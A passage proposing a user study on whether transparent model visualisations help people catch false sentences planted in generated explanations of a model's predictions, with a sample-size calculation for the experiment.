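The researchers would score decisions separately for cases the model gets right and cases it gets wrong, because an average can hide overreliance, as it did in the loan experiment. They would also plant a false sentence in some narratives, such as one that reverses the effect of an input, and record who noticed. Participants would rate their understanding before and after predicting the model's output for altered cases. A fall in the ratings would show an illusion of depth, meaning that participants had thought they understood the model better than they did.

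Such an experiment needs many more people than the bike study had. For an 80% chance of detecting a given difference between two groups, a common rule of thumb is

people per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / difference)².

Participants' average errors in the bike study had a standard deviation of about 20 rentals, so detecting a difference of 5 rentals would take about 16 × (20/5)², or 256 people per group. Testing whether text helps more when people can see the curves would take twice as many per group, or about 2,000 people in the four main groups, because it compares two differences. This is feasible, since Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people for a single experiment.

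The planted errors would be the most direct test of combining the two approaches. If people who saw the curves caught more false sentences than people who didn't, a transparent model would make generated text safer for ordinary readers. Otherwise, protecting those readers would depend on a program that checks each narrative against the model before anyone reads it.
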